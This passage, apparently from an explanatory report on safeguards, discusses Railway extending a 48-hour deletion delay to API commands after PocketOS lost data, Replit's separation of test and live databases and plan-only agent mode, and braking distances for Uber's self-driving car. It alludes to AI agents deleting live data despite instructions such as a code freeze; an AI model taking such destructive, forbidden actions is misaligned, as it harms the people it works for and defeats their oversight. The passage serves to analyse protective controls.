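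A safeguard also has to cover every route to the harmful action. Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers used its website, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another customer lost a volume through the same kind of command. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation said. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion, according to Abdelwahab.

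Fortune (2025) reported that Replit began separating test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze on changes. Instructions in the agent's prompt, like those in both cases, do not belong in the table because they work only if the agent follows them.

A pedestrian's death can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup, so in physical systems these safeguards have to act before the harm. An independent braking system can stop a car whose planner has missed someone, but it needs its own sensors and predictions. A lower speed limit needs neither, and it shortens the stopping distance whether or not the car's world model includes people who cross outside crosswalks. At the maximum braking that Uber's software allowed, a car needs about 29 meters to stop from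 45 mph and about 9 meters from 25 mph.
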